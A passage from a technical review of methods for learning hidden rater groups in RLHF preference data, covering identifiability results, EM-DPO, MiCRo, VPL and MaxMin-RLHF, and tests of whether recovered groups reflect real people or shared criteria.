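- A rater's weights are unrelated to the features of the responses they see.
- The distribution of weights has finite moments that don't grow too fast, which rules out very heavy tails.

Real preference data may not meet these conditions. In PRISM, people wrote their own prompts, so what they saw probably depended on what they cared about. A developer also can't easily produce text with every combination of features.

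The result about two-way choices is narrower than the paper's claim that binary comparisons are insufficient "regardless of dataset size", because it allows any distribution of weights. A developer who assumes exactly two groups can learn more. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that anonymous two-way choices almost always determine both groups' scores and shares if there are at least five items and we know how often each item beats every other. Five items give ten win rates for nine unknowns (four score differences for each group and one share), while four items give only six win rates for seven unknowns.

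"Almost always" here means generic identifiability. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) contrasts this with strict identifiability, which requires a unique solution for every possible set of parameters. Generic identifiability allows exceptions that have zero probability if the parameters are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Two equal and exactly opposite groups are one such exception. Both definitions treat solutions that differ only in how the groups are numbered as the same.

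Groups that come close to an exception are still very hard to find. Suppose one group's scores fall by 2 at each step from A to B to C, and the other group's rise by 2. Showing at two standard errors that a single Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit would typically take about 270 labels on each of the three pairs if the groups are 70% and 30% of raters, but about 96,000 on each pair if they are 51% and 49%. The developer would then know only that the single model is wrong.

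Keeping rater identifiers is usually cheaper. If half the raters pick the long answer 80% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time, two choices by the same rater will agree on length 68% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone chooses at random. This uses the same information as the repeated judgments that Saravanan and colleagues recommend, but the two comparisons don't have to be the same.

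Chidambaram and colleagues also show that enough varied comparisons from one person determine that person's weights. This requires at least as many comparisons as there are features, which could mean thousands for a realistic reward model. The proof also uses the person's exact probability of choosing each response, which can't be determined from a single label. Placing someone in one of a few groups takes much less data than estimating all their weights.

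### EM-DPO and its tests

Chidambaram and colleagues' training method, EM-DPO, replaces each group's score function with a language model. It starts with $K$ copies of the same model and gives each group an equal share. It then uses the models' implied scores to calculate the probability that each rater belongs to each group, trains each copy by DPO with those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps. The method also accepts choices among three or more responses.

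One experiment tested it on the worst case from the theory. Each simulated user had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites, and gave one label by choosing the phrase that suited them best. The table shows how often the trained models predicted each personality's choices. Where there are several models, the figure is for the one that fits that personality best.

| Method | First personality (30% of users) | Its opposite (30%) | Third personality (40%) |
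|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO models, personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved predictions for the two opposed personalities, as the theory suggests, but slightly worsened them for the third. Average accuracy, weighted by the number of users, rose from 58.0% to 60.4%. Choosing among three options also gives more information than choosing between two, so some of the gain might have occurred even without opposed groups. The large gap to the last row suggests that the method was still far from recovering the personalities.

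The other experiment used real opinion polls to simulate 1,500 training users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each user answered 32 questions, choosing answers at random in the same proportions as poll respondents from their country. EM-DPO averaged 74.2% accuracy, weighted by each country's share of users, compared with 73.9% for a single DPO model. The improvement was clearer in the margin between the scores of chosen and rejected answers, which was larger with EM-DPO in all four countries.

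This test provides limited evidence about real people for two reasons. The simulated users had no individual opinions beyond their country's percentages, while a real person's answers tend to be related to one another. Also, separate models trained with the countries known reached only 74.8%, so even recovering the groups perfectly would probably have gained little.

### Groups of people or different criteria?

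A mixture model can fit the data well without finding any groups of people. If everyone wants accuracy in medical answers and humor in jokes, a model with two score functions will fit better than one with a single function, even though all the raters agree.

*MiCRo* is a method that could find either. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the weights of the score functions depend on the prompt and ignore who gave each label:

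$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big)$$

A small network called a router computes the weights $f_k(x)$, which sum to one. The model does not take a product over each rater's labels, so it does not link one person's choices. A training term pushes the weights toward equality to keep a single score function from dominating.

Shen and colleagues designed their tests so that the score functions represented criteria. HelpSteer2 has scores for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, and they turned each attribute's scores into a separate set of pairwise choices. They removed training pairs on which all the attributes agreed, then mixed the rest without labeling which attribute had produced each choice. They did the same with RPR, a dataset that covers criteria such as humor and scientific rigor.

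MiCRo separated these criteria well. When the researchers picked the best of its score functions for each criterion, accuracy averaged 92.1% on RPR and 81.1% on HelpSteer2. These accuracies were 40% and 6.8% higher, in relative terms, than those of a single reward model. A mixture with fixed weights did almost as well, with MiCRo ahead by 5.5% on RPR and 1.1% on HelpSteer2, so most of the benefit came from having several score functions.

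Choosing the best score function requires knowing which criterion applies. MiCRo's second stage therefore adds a description of the criterion to each prompt and adjusts the router using 50 such examples per criterion. MiCRo then scored 82.2% on RPR, compared with 65.9% for the single reward model and 78.4% for the fixed mixture. On HelpSteer2 it scored 78.3%, compared with 76.3% and 76.0% respectively. Only MiCRo's router received the description, so part of its lead comes from extra information about what the user wanted.

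Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each person by a list of numbers, $z$, instead of a group. Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), trains two networks together. An encoder reads several of a rater's labeled comparisons and produces a probability distribution $q(z)$ for that rater. A reward model then scores responses using both the text and a $z$ drawn from the distribution. Training maximizes:

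$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big] - \text{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards predicting the person's choices. The second keeps $q$ close to a standard distribution $p$, so the encoder should produce an unusual description only when the evidence supports it. People can differ slightly or greatly in this model, which seems more realistic than a few fixed types. Chidambaram and colleagues also acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuous spectrum.

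VPL needs several labels from each rater, and it models the person rather than the prompt. But in its language-model tests, each user again represented a single criterion. Poddar and colleagues created two users from the UltraFeedback dataset, one who always chose the more helpful response and one who always chose the more honest one. They removed the pairs on which the users agreed. The table shows how often each method predicted a user's choice, with GPT-2 as the underlying model.

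| Simulated users | One reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Two users with different rankings of pets, all comparisons | 94.9% | 100% |
| The same two users, only comparisons where they disagree | 63.3% | 100% |
| Two UltraFeedback users | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Four UltraFeedback users | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The 25-point gain for two UltraFeedback users depends on the test's design. When two equally common users disagree on every pair, any single reward model is right exactly half the time. The first row is probably closer to ordinary preference data, because the users agree on most comparisons and the single model already does well. These users also label consistently, so one label on a pair they disagree about is enough in principle to tell them apart, while real raters would take more labels.

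Rater identifiers would help determine whether the score functions in a mixture represent groups of people or criteria that everyone shares. After fitting a model like MiCRo to MultiPref, a developer could check which score function best explains each label. If the prompt predicts the best function and the rater's identity adds nothing, the functions are shared criteria. If the same function best explains certain raters' labels across many kinds of prompts, those raters are better candidates for a group.

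### What to do with the groups

Separate models give each group what it prefers, but the developer has to find out which model each user needs. With VPL, a new user would answer between two and eight survey questions. Poddar and colleagues halved the number needed by choosing the most informative questions, though they showed this in simulated robot tasks, not with language models. MiCRo's router can work without a survey if the user states what they want or the prompt makes it clear.

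When users are anonymous, one model has to serve everyone. Shirali and colleagues favor maximizing the average score, which favors a large group over a small one when their preferences are equally strong. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead try to protect the worst-off group. Their method first finds groups with a simpler version of EM, which assigns each rater wholly to the group whose reward model best explains their labels. It then trains a language model by reinforcement learning, adjusting the model at every step to raise the score of the group with the lowest average.

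They tested this with GPT-4 playing raters who had been told what to prefer. In one test, a pooled reward model learned from two groups of raters in different proportions:

| Size of the first group relative to the second | Accuracy for the first group | Accuracy for the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

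With a single reward model, predictions for a group outnumbered only two to one were no better than chance. When Chakraborty and colleagues instead used EM to fit two reward models to 60 simulated users, it placed every user in the right group after four rounds.

A language model trained to protect the worst-off group then beat its starting version 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. Training on a pooled reward model with a 10-to-1 split between the groups gave 55.1% and 45.1%. A pooled model with equal groups is a fairer comparison, because the EM experiment also used groups of equal size, and it scored 56.0% and 52.0%. Across three pairs of groups, the average gain over that baseline was about three points. Each win rate comes from 50 prompts, giving it a margin of error of roughly 14 points, although all six differences favored the new method.

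The groups' preferences may also have been easy to reconcile. In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A review can be both, and the trained model wrote reviews that were positive and short. A pooled model wrote positive but long reviews.

Protecting the worst-off group is harder to justify when groups want incompatible things. Suppose 99% of raters prefer a correct dose in a medical answer, and 1% consistently prefer a dangerous one. If each group values its favorite answer at 1 and the other at 0, the method does best for the worst-off group by giving each answer half the time. A tiny group of saboteurs or misinformed raters would then have as much influence as everyone else combined. Shen and colleagues note a similar risk in MiCRo, where a score function may represent harmful preferences. They recommend testing each function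 against safety datasets and switching off any that fail.

The labels don't fix a zero point for each group's scores, so which group looks worst off can also be arbitrary. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by measuring regret, the difference between a group's score for its own best model and its score for the shared one. Their training starts with equal weights for all groups and repeatedly raises the weights of those with the most regret.

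This lowered the largest regret of any group from 3.18 with a single DPO model to 1.73 in the poll experiment, and from 4.14 to 3.44 in the personality experiment. However, the researchers measured regret with the models EM-DPO had learned, so the figures show fairness between the recovered groups, which may not match the real ones. Regret also depends on the scale of the scores, so groups that choose more decisively will appear to lose more. Poddar and colleagues remove differences in scale by replacing each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that response to others. This is a Borda count for one person, and it no longer shows how strongly they feel.

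### Are the recovered groups real?

EM divides raters into as many groups as the developer asks for. Extra groups can only improve the best possible fit to the training data, so the fit can't show how many groups exist.

Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of groups using extra validation data from each simulated group, which a developer wouldn't have for hidden groups in practice. Accuracy showed no trend as they added groups, but the score margins peaked or leveled off at four, so they used four groups in both experiments, even though one experiment contained only three personalities. Shen and colleagues similarly found that MiCRo's performance stayed fairly stable once there were enough score functions. This makes the choice less risky for prediction, but good predictions are compatible with several numbers of groups.

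Real groups should also reappear when the developer repeats the fit. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that EM is sensitive to its starting point, and they start theirs from a simpler clustering method. Group 1 in one run may be group 2 in another, so a developer can compare runs by checking whether pairs of raters who share a group in one also share a group in the other. Poddar and colleagues' GPT-2 accuracies varied little over three runs, but stable accuracy is weaker evidence, because two runs could predict equally well while dividing the raters differently.

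Predicting the choices of new raters is a stricter test. The developer can use half of a new rater's labels to assign the rater to a group and the other half to check the group's predictions. If the groups are real, these predictions should be more accurate than a pooled model's, and the advantage should disappear when the developer shuffles the rater identifiers before fitting.

Identifying hidden subgroups may barely raise overall accuracy, even when the groups are real. For example, if two groups make up 70% and 30% of annotators, and on a tenth of comparisons they choose a given response 80% and 20% of the time respectively, knowing everyone's group raises overall accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. On those comparisons, though, it raises accuracy for the smaller group from 20% to 80%. It therefore makes sense to report results separately for comparisons where the predictions for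 the groups differ.

Chidambaram et al., Chakraborty et al. and Poddar et al. all tested their methods on simulated raters whose groups they had created, and Shen et al. used criteria. These experiments show that the methods can recover groups that exist, but they provide no direct evidence that the people who rate chatbot responses fall into such groups.

### Do demographic traits match the groups?

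Some recent evidence from real people suggests that asking raters for their age, gender or country would be a poor substitute for fitting a mixture model. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) grouped people who had labeled tweets as sexist or not into three clusters based on how they labeled. Cluster membership had no significant association with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country in separate tests of each trait on the English-language data. The raters included 174 men and 174 women, and each cluster was split almost evenly between them. The paper also cites an earlier finding that demographic traits explained only about 8% of the variance in sexism labels.

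The test could have missed a modest association. With three clusters of equal size, 348 raters would give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the clusters were 60%, 50% and 40% women. The chance would be lower for traits with many categories, such as country. Testing one trait at a time could also miss a group defined by a combination of traits, such as young women in one country. People may also divide differently over sexism in tweets than over which chatbot response they prefer.

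Even a trait that is clearly associated with a group can be a poor guide to who belongs to it. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) points out that a trait may strongly predict how labels vary while people who share it still disagree with each other. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, and 60% of the women and 40% of the men belong to a group that prefers long answers. Guessing a rater's group from their gender would be right 60% of the time. If members of that group pick the long answer 80% of the time and everyone else picks it 20% of the time, guessing from one contested label would be right 80% of the time, and guessing from four would be right 90% of the time.

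PRISM would be well suited to comparing recovered groups with demographic traits in preference data, because it combines detailed profiles with an average of about 45 scores per person. The mixture model would have to account for the prompts that people chose to write. Otherwise, it might group people by a shared interest in a subject such as politics rather than by a shared view of what makes a good answer.
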